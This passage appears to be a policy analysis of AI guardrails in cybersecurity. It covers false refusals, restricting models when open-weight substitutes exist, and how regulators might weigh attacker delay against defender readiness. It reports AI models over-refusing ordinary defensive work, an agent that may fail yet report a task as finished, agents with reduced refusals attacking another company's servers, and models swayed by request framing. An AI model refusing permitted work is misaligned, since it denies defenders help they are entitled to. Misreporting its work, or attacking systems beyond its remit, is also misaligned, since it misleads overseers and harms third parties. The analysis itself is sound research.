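Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, have measured false blocks in the most detail. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 responded to the requests and refused 12.2% of them overall. The open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%.

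Refusals were concentrated in some of the tasks where defenders most need help. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weak points), 34.3% about analysing malware and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests for log analysis, the job that Hugging Face later couldn't get done, though the students may not have pasted in thousands of live attack commands.

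The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other requests. To test whether the models were reacting to particular words, Campbell and colleagues trained a program to predict refusals. Using attack-related terms and claims of authorisation, it scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning, it scored 0.827. The models seem to refuse requests that generally resemble harmful ones, which is more sophisticated than matching a list of forbidden words but still blocks requests from defenders.

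The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that claimed authorisation, for instance by mentioning being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed such claims and kept the technical content, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, in which attackers often pose as security researchers. It makes sense for a model to give little weight to a claim that anyone can type. But counting the claim against the user is justified only if attackers make it more often than defenders do, and nobody has shown that in this setting.

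The measurements have some problems. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of several phrases, including "could be used for", so it could have counted a full answer that ended with a warning. Three of the researchers read 200 responses and classified 35% as refusals, compared with the program's 50%. Their classifications matched the program's for 80% of the responses. These figures imply that about 35 of the program's 100 refusals in the sample were wrong, and that it missed about five real ones. If the same error rates hold across the whole collection, the mistakes roughly cancel out (0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.123), so the overall rate may be about right. The breakdown by wording is less reliable, because a request that mentions an exploit is more likely to get an answer with a warning attached.

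Campbell and colleagues also treat every request as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned competition. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A provider that had only the text would have good reason to hesitate, so a refusal isn't necessarily a poor judgment of the text.

Refusals would probably hinder an automated defender more than they hindered the students. A person can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent hardening a server may fail and still report the task as finished. The agent's standing instructions are also likely to state that it is authorised, and in the competition data, requests that said this were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues didn't test agents, so this is a prediction.

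The evidence on newer models consists mostly of company statements and complaints. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) at Fable 5's launch that the company knew it would initially block some benign requests. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Anthropic said the guardrails were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never mention security, so the rate for security staff could be far higher. It also counts correct blocks together with false ones. Anthropic didn't immediately respond when The Register asked it to quantify refusals.

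Security researchers quickly noticed the blocks. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team, who complained that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a similar problem from before Fable. In April, Helton asked Anthropic's coding tool about new configuration options in Git, a standard program for tracking changes to code, and received a notice that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. These reports show that guardrails sometimes block ordinary work, but we can't estimate the rate from them because users rarely write about requests that succeed.

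Some broader tests count both kinds of error. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares the filters on three cloud platforms using prompts that range from harmless questions to malicious instructions. For security work, Campbell and colleagues want developers to report how often their models refuse authorised users and how often they help attackers. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, asks for tests that draw on the experience of working security staff, and warns policymakers not to assume that American models are useful for defence in practice. A regulator could require these reports and tests without deciding how strict a filter should be.

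### Judging the content of a request

Linder, Segal and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, would replace broad bans on topics with rules that weigh the danger of each request against its value to defenders. To show how inconsistent current models can be, they used a request to copy files that probably contained passwords out of a cloud account and then delete the activity logs. Three frontier models refused the request when it was introduced one way and complied when it was introduced another way, although the actions were identical. They conclude that a policy should judge the technical content of a request and ignore the user's stated purpose, because people can lie about their purpose.

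The framework rates a request on five properties. "Offensive action contribution" is the share of an attack's work that the model would do. It is zero for a request to check code for syntax errors, small for a request to scan the code for security flaws, and meaningful if the user adds "write an exploit". If the user also asks the model to find targets and run the exploit against them, the model would do nearly all of the work. "Offensive risk" is the harm that would follow if the user were malicious, from a minor leak to loss of life. "Technical complexity" is the expertise that the answer would supply, which matters because users can get simple help from a search engine anyway.

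The two remaining properties measure how much a refusal would hurt defenders. "Defensive benefit" is how much the answer could improve the security of the user's organisation, and "expected frequency" is how often legitimate users make such requests. An organisation then writes a rule that combines the ratings. A very restrictive rule might allow only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, while a looser one might accept medium risk when the benefit is significant. The framework doesn't specify a best rule, since that depends on how much risk the organisation will tolerate.

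Linder and colleagues compare two requests for making a program start automatically, one on Windows when a user logs in and the other on a Cisco network device when it boots. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same category. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk, beginner-level and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon. A policy that used these ratings could allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one, whereas a ban on the technique would refuse both.

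The researchers developed the framework by trial and error. Security experts wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious requests, rated each request's properties, and looked for pairs with identical ratings that a sensible policy might treat differently. They revised the properties whenever they found such a pair, and stopped when they could find no more obvious ones. They then applied three sample policies to a set of requests to show that the ratings could produce different decisions. This tested whether the categories make useful distinctions, but the researchers didn't build a filter or measure how many attackers and defenders it would block, so the framework can't yet supply the percentages in the base-rate example.

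The framework would be hard to turn into a working filter. People produced the ratings, but a provider would need software to do it. Experts sometimes disagreed, especially about how common a request is, because they had worked in different organisations. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker can split an operation into parts that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as an example, and they recommend additional controls that assess requests together.

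Anthropic has since tried something similar in biology, with mildly encouraging results. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company rewrote its rules to describe benign uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. It reports that the new version blocks many fewer benign requests and still generally catches the harmful ones. This is the developer's own assessment, and cybersecurity may be harder, but it suggests that some false blocks come from badly written rules and can be avoided without sacrificing safety.

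Rules of this kind would probably have allowed Hugging Face's requests. Reconstructing an attack from a log contributes little to a new attack, and Linder and colleagues rate a similar request to analyse network logs as having significant defensive benefit. The hired penetration tester would gain less, because a tester and a criminal can send exactly the same request for an exploit, and a provider following the framework must then give both the same answer. The framework helps the provider choose which requests to answer, but telling these two users apart requires information from outside the conversation, such as verified identity.

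### What an imperfect filter can still do

Attackers can get around any guardrail, but Anthropic defends filters by arguing that they make bypasses harder and that later analysis of suspicious accounts can catch some of what gets through.

Even a filter that misses some harmful requests is useful, because repeated attempts leave a record. If, again with assumed figures, a provider suspends an account after five blocked requests, and the filter blocks each of an attacker's requests independently with a probability of 95%, about 77% of attackers would lose their accounts before getting an answer (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). They could open new accounts, but each would take time and perhaps money, and would give investigators another record to compare. Attackers would do better than this if they found one wording that kept working.

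The same rule would also penalize defenders. A security analyst who sends 100 legitimate requests through a filter with a 5% false-block rate would get five blocks on average, and would have about a 56% chance of reaching the limit. Delangue's complaint about flagged accounts is therefore reasonable. Evidence from filters is valuable only if the provider examines it properly, for instance by having a person review an account's whole record before suspending it.

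The Hugging Face attack provides some support for filters. OpenAI had run its agents with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that it uses on its public products. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. A developer's judgement of its own safeguards is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because thousands of linked actions against another company's servers are much easier to recognise than a single ambiguous request. A provider can reasonably be quick to stop an agent that is breaking into a network even if it is slow to block a single question about malware.

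## What does restricting one model achieve when others are available?

Restricting one model prevents only the harm that blocked users can't cause by other means, such as a rival's model or a downloaded one. To estimate how much harm a restriction prevents, a regulator needs to know how many blocked users would switch and how well the alternatives would work for them.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If a free video explains how to pick a lock as well as a model does, the model's marginal risk is close to zero, even if the transcript looks alarming.

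*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing tools already pose. If the concern is a gang breaking into hospitals through their remote log-in software, the assessor first specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and which part of the attack the model would help with. The second step is to estimate the risk without the model, since gangs already get in with stolen passwords and older tools. The third is to examine existing defences, such as patches and backups. The fourth is to gather evidence of the marginal risk, perhaps from a trial in which some testers use the new model and others only the older tools. The fifth is to ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, which may not last long if the software's maintainers can use the same model to find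 and fix the flaws. The last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

In a summary for Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, the researchers point out that tracing the whole path to harm reveals more ways to intervene. An assessor who reaches the fifth step may decide that protecting the log-in software would achieve more than restricting the model.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse in early 2024 and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought it was low for some uses, including the automated search for software flaws. That judgement is now out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. Kapoor and colleagues'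 method still applies, and they expected its results to change as models and defences changed.

A regulator who measures marginal risk only against the latest available models can miss a large cumulative increase. If ten successive releases each raise expected harm by 5%, together they raise it by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though no single release looks dangerous. A regulator should therefore also compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the level of harm in a particular year.

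### How switching reduces the benefit

A simple formula shows how much switching matters. Let b be the share of attackers that a restriction blocks, and s the share of blocked attackers who switch to another model. Let r be how well the substitute works compared with the original, so that r is 1 for an equally good model and 0 for a useless one. Attackers who get past the restriction still cause a share 1 − b of the original harm, and those who switch cause b·s·r. What remains is the share of harm prevented:

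b(1 − s·r)

The values in this table are assumptions.

| Blocked (b) | Switch (s) | Quality of substitute (r) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 1 | 19% |
| 99% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 57% |
| 95% | 40% | 1 | 57% |

When an equally good substitute is available, a restriction that blocks 95% of attackers prevents only about a fifth of the harm, and blocking 99% adds less than one percentage point. Halving either the substitute's quality or the share of attackers who switch to it triples the reduction in harm.

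Switching also affects how many false blocks are acceptable. The original filter in the earlier base-rate example was worth having if blocking an attacker's request prevented more than 5.2 times the harm of blocking a legitimate one. If four in five attackers switch to an equally good model, each block prevents only a fifth as much harm on average, and the required ratio rises to about 26. Defenders can switch too, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, which reduces the harm of a false block. If they switched as easily and successfully as attackers, the ratio would return to 5.2 and the filter would have less effect on both groups. But switching may be harder for defenders. A hospital's security staff, for example, may need new hardware and, unlike a criminal, someone's approval before they can run a downloaded model.

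The formula leaves out these burdens on defenders and treats all attackers as equally harmful. Suppose that 90 of 100 attackers cause one unit of harm each and the other ten cause 50 each, for a total of 590. If the 20 who don't switch to another model are all minor attackers, a filter that blocks 95% of them prevents 19 units, which is 3% of the harm instead of the 19% the formula gives. The formula could also understate the filter's benefit, because the most ambitious attacks may depend most on having the best model.

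The formula also leaves out time, though switching takes effort and r changes whenever somebody releases a better model, and it leaves out what providers lose when attackers leave. An attacker who moves to a downloaded model escapes monitoring and may pay less, so r could exceed 1. If s is 80%, the restriction would increase total harm once r passed 1.25.

Both s and r depend on how many models a rule covers. When Fable 5 went offline in June, attackers could still turn to other closed models. A rule for every leading developer would leave open-weight models as the main substitute. Many of these are Chinese. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the voluntary American framework for reviewing models so far doesn't seem to cover open ones.

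### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, or how long ago the best closed models were at the level open-weight models have now reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies a similar index to cybersecurity. AISI ran its own cyber tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) rely on past trends.

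| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026 | Past trends | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
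| Raschka, December 2026 | Frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in task length. AISI's short tests consist of 70 problems, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Its main long test requires the model to complete 32 steps in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on the long test, though AISI has few such networks and considers this the weaker evidence. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reached a similar conclusion about a later model, finding that the strongest closed models lead more in keeping a long operation going after setbacks than in basic knowledge.

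The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes two security evaluations that found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, which would imply almost no lag. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, says the standard comparisons run every model in a simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

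It isn't clear that the gap is closing steadily. AISI's estimate has fallen, to a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a slight rise in Epoch's estimate, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A regulator planning around any one of these figures should allow for an error of a few months.

A lag in months also doesn't give us r, because six months may mean a small difference in ability when progress is slow and a large one after a sudden jump. Direct comparisons of success are closer to what the formula needs. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight Kimi K3 in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed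 reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In a later test by the evaluation company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model 81%, according to WIRED reporting relayed in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

Those ratios are about 0.6 and 0.9. If we use them as r and keep b and s as before, a restriction would prevent about half the harm in the first case and a quarter in the second. These figures are very rough. An attack that stops halfway may do no damage, which would make the true r lower. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in the Vals test, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

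The value of r also depends on the target. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. For an attack on a small clinic, r may already be close to 1. It is probably lower for a bank with a good security team, but AISI's tests can't confirm this because its networks contain no active defenders.

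### The adaptation buffer

While r is well below 1, defenders have time to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon use other researchers' term, "adaptation buffer", for the period between a dual-use capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, when society can build resilience. AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

Anthropic began offering Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months before, meaning those of March or April. This doesn't prove that the open-weight model matched Mythos, and AISI had warned that its measured lag couldn't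 be used to predict whether open-weight models would replicate the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

A competitor can shorten the buffer by training its model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai used distillation to build GLM-5.2, but Axios presents the claim as unproven and Z.ai didn't respond. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation extremely difficult to stop, and add that other states could develop the same capabilities themselves.

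The developer of an open-weight model can also lengthen the buffer slightly. In August, Z.ai decided to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release them immediately, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners. It then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks is enough to repair a few important programs, but many hospitals would need longer to install the repairs.

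The buffer has drawbacks even when it works. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that holding back a model delays its benefits, including innovations that could save lives. Outsiders also can't easily check a developer's claims about a model they can't use, such as whether Mythos really was "game-changing". Government testers can reduce this problem, as AISI did by testing Mythos Preview, but the public still has to trust the testers. The organisations that receive early access also gain an advantage over those that don't, and the ones chosen may not be those that most need protection.

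### Capability that comes from outside the model

A weaker model can partly catch up without any change to the model itself. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements "non-model gains" and divide them into three types. Inference gain comes from running more computation for each answer, for instance by having the model try a problem many times and comparing the results. Systems gain comes from tools and scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tasks and passes its work between steps. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified list of otherwise unknown software flaws.

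How a model is run can greatly affect its performance. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family match larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

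A rule that relies on testing each model before release will miss much of this, because the developer can't foresee every tool people will later attach. Once somebody builds a good scaffold, others can copy it freely. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly ask what an attacker could get out of a model with a given amount of time and resources, rather than looking for the model's absolute limit. A regulator could require tests of that kind and have them repeated as scaffolds improve.

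However, non-model gains don't necessarily raise r, because people can apply them to the restricted model too. Goemans and colleagues think complex systems may gain more from a better base model than from a weaker one. Extra computation may help an open-weight model catch up on short tasks while the best closed models move further ahead on long ones.

Small models create a related problem for rules based on the amount of computation used in training, such as the threshold of 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one fixed score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated that ten older data-centre chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide enough computing power for campaigns of disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning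 fraud. Lowering the threshold isn't an easy solution, because ordinary business and academic work that Puri examined, such as predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than the attacks. Test scores can exaggerate usefulness, however, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns.

### Is a delay worth having?

Critics accept that restricting a model may slow attackers down, but doubt that the delay justifies the drawbacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that efforts to keep models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from patching software and strengthening infrastructure. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, for 2027 while tightening control over models. Restriction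 also gives a few companies and agencies power over who may use AI.

The concern about power is well founded after the events of June, but the evidence that restrictions divert resources is weaker. The administration both proposed the cut and restricted the models, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. Developers also pay for most guardrails themselves, and that money wouldn't otherwise go to a hospital's IT department. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

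Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that policymakers should assume sophisticated attackers will eventually get capable models regardless of the rules. He says restrictions may at best delay these attackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. In June, Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. That conclusion was premature, since Kimi K3 still performed far below the best closed models in July. Williamson's assumption is much safer, but it leaves open how much defenders could do before attackers get capable models.

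Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use log-in software with a flaw that attackers will exploit as soon as they have a good enough model. If nobody repairs the software, delaying attackers' access to such a model only postpones 1,000 break-ins. But if the maintainers get the model first and write a patch at once, and a tenth of the hospitals still unpatched install it each month, about 340 are safe after four months and 520 after seven (1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34 and 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52). A delay of seven months instead of four would therefore protect about 180 more hospitals. If the restriction blocks the maintainers too, the number protected could fall to zero.

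The example is optimistic in one respect, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Hospitals that wait may therefore lose their protection well before attackers have a model able to find the flaw unaided.

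There is some evidence that defenders have used the time. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. These companies disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which couldn't take part, and about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. The second comparison is probably fairer. However, Anthropic chose the participants, and the disclosed flaws haven't necessarily been repaired.

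Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a flood of critical flaw disclosures in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But he thinks more people and money are going into repairs, and that the strain on incident responders looks like "the system working". Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, is less confident that defenders can keep up, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. This is a good argument for delay, because it would give slow defenders such as hospitals the time they need more than others do.

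The case for restricting a model is strongest when its capability is new, the best substitute is clearly worse and defenders already have access. The case weakens as open-weight models catch up, while the restriction continues to hinder any defenders it blocks. A regulator could therefore give each restriction an expiry date and renew it only if new tests still show a substantial gap between the model and its best substitute.

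## How would a regulator assess effects on the whole system?

If a restricted model is still well ahead of its best substitute, the restriction is probably slowing some attackers. Whether it also reduces harm depends on how quickly defenders are making repairs and how a successful attack would affect the public, and no test of a model alone can measure either. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". They consider incident response to cyberattacks relatively mature but found little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI-related risks. A regulator would therefore have to build its assessment largely from methods that AI developers, testing institutes and bank supervisors developed for narrower purposes.

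### From a public service to a decision

The assessment should start with a function that society depends on, such as a region's water supply, rather than with a model. The regulator first decides what would count as failure, for instance a day when more than 1% of households have no safe water. It then traces what the function depends on. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A water company similarly needs electricity, treatment chemicals and the software its engineers use to control pumps from home.

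The regulator then writes threat scenarios. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how to do this by starting with the worst outcomes and working out how an attacker could cause them. Each scenario covers the attacker, the flaw, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The scenario writers also state their assumptions about the attacker's skills and tools, and look for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers now find hardest. A ransomware gang might easily enter a water company's office network but know nothing about the machines that run the pumps. A model that explained those machines would then add far more danger than one that wrote better phishing emails.

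A regulator interested in total harm needs separate scenarios for the most skilled and best-funded groups and for large numbers of novices, because different attackers gain different things from a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' own thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the most capable groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Developers also haven't settled how to count a small advantage that a model gives to thousands of novices at once.

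The baseline is the harm expected over the same period without the model, as in an assessment of marginal risk. For the water supply, the regulator would collect incident records, count the companies running an out-of-date version of the remote-control software, and test what the best open-weight model can do against that version.

The regulator can then estimate how the new model changes what attackers and defenders can do. To measure the effect on attackers, testers can run the model against a replica of a water company's network and compare its results with those of the older tools. To measure the effect on defenders, they can give the model to the software's maintainers and see how much sooner the maintainers find and fix flaws. In a similar exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models over two weeks to search a test copy of their own research platform, and fixed several real problems,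 including one that let malicious actors impersonate other users. This is encouraging, but AISI's engineers know far more about these models than most water company engineers do, and a count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

The estimate for defenders should also include new weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues point out that when one or a few models become dominant, a subtle flaw in them becomes ubiquitous. If every water company relied on the same model to monitor its network, an attacker who learned to evade that model could evade it at all of them.

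The regulator applies the same scenarios to each policy option. The options should include doing nothing, restricting the model, helping defenders, and doing both. The regulator reports a range for each result and identifies which assumptions, if changed, would change the ranking of the policies. A single figure for expected harm would hide the fact that some inputs are measurements and others are an expert's guesses.

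Finally, the regulator has to say in advance which findings would lead to action, or people will argue over what each result means. The Frontier Model Forum compares several kinds of threshold. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk. A threshold based on risk is hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. As a compromise, developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to carry out a whole attack without human help.

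A system-level trigger would also depend on the state of the defences. The regulator might set it to go off when a widely available model can break into the replica unaided and more than 10% of water companies still have the flaw it used. The software's maintainers would then get emergency access to the best model, and the companies would have seven days to install the patch or disconnect. This trigger could go off without a new model if repairs fell behind.

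### What to measure

Most of the useful measures for cybersecurity are lengths of time, and they are comparable only if everyone measures between the same two events.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the intruder's entry until staff notice | Intrusions that nobody ever noticed |
| Time to patch | From the maintainer's learning of a flaw until a corrected version is available | Whether anyone installs it |
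| Time to deploy | From the patch's release until 95% of systems run it | The slowest 5%, which may include a large city |
| Time to recover | From the loss of service until its return to a stated level | The difference between a rehearsal and a real attack |
| Share of exposed systems | Systems with an unrepaired flaw, divided by all systems, on a given day | How many people depend on each one |

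These five quantities give little indication of whether the water keeps flowing while the computers are down. Bengio and colleagues give two examples of how to absorb a cyberattack: dividing a network into segments, so that an intruder can't reach all of it, and switching to backup equipment. A regulator should therefore also measure how many hours each company can run its pumps by hand. In biology it would measure different quantities, such as the share of synthetic DNA orders that suppliers screen.

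Defences can also do harm. A water company that shut down its pumps at every alarm would score very well on time to detect, but its customers would often lose their water. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes 134 simulated attacks, about 30 for each kind of defender, and scores the damage from the attack separately from the harm done by the response. The automated defender that suffered the least damage from attacks also did the most harm on average through its own responses. Human operators were the best at avoiding false alerts.

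Measurements like these are scarce, and some of the existing data on preparedness are opinions. For example, a World Economic Forum survey, reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, asked 409 people in 57 countries how ready they thought their countries were for attacks on critical infrastructure. The British government's advice suggests how short the measured times would have to be. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber-defence agency, advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

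### A worked example: the exposure window

Suppose 1,000 water companies use the same remote-control software, and a new model can find and exploit flaws in it. Attackers get this capability on day 0 if the developer doesn't restrict access to the model, and on day 120 if it does, when they can use a rival's model or a downloaded one. Without help, the software's maintainers and the water companies finish repairing the flaws on day 180. They finish on day 90 if a defender programme gives the maintainers the model and sends engineers to help the companies install the patches.

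The exposure window is the number of days from when attackers gain the capability until the last repair, or zero if the repairs finish first. The last two columns of the table also assume that companies make repairs at a steady rate from day 0. A company-day is one company exposed for one day.

| Policy | Attackers able | Repairs finished | Days of exposure | Company-days of exposure | Companies exposed when attackers become able |
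|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Day 0 | Day 180 | 180 | 90,000 | 1,000 |
| Restriction alone | Day 120 | Day 180 | 60 | 10,000 | 333 |
| Programme alone | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 | 45,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | Day 120 | Day 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing both is best on every measure, and a regulator that can do only one would choose the restriction. That choice depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need 120 days to find a substitute. If they need only 80, restriction alone leaves 100 days of exposure, compared with 90 for the programme, so the programme is better. The two are equal at a delay of 90 days. Raschka's lowest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind was 93 days, which would make the two options nearly equal.

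The restriction does better when measured in company-days, because many companies have already made their repairs by the time attackers arrive. On that measure it remains the better option unless the delay falls below about 53 days. The last column matters most if attackers can strike every vulnerable company at once. In that case the programme alone achieves nothing, since no company has made any repairs on day 0, while the restriction saves two-thirds of the companies. A regulator therefore has to estimate how fast attackers could work through a list of targets before deciding which column to use.

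The restriction might also fail. If attackers have a one-in-four chance of getting the capability on day 0 anyway, perhaps through a jailbreak or a stolen account, the average exposure rises to 90 days (0.25 × 180 + 0.75 × 60) and the restriction loses its advantage over the programme. The same happens if the restriction keeps the model from the people making repairs and delays them by 30 days. A delay of 120 days would bring the exposure back to 180 days, the same as without the restriction.

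With both measures in place, the programme could run 30 days late, or the restriction could end 30 days early, without any exposure. This margin for error is a better argument for combining them than the zero in the table, which depends on four invented dates.

### What simulated attacks can contribute

A regulator would need realistic tests to replace the invented date on which attackers become able to break in. AISI runs some of the most demanding ones on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step test that Kimi K3 later attempted. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which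 focuses on industrial equipment and so is more relevant to a water company's pumps. AISI cautioned that this failure didn't show the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A regulator that had judged industrial systems safe based on the April result would have been wrong within weeks, even though the developer hadn't released a new model.

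As in the tests of Kimi K3, the models began with access to the network and faced no active defenders. They also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore couldn't show how much difference better defences would make, which a regulator would need to know to assess effects on the whole system.

AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the NCSC. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on each machine. In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed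 every time. The models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools.

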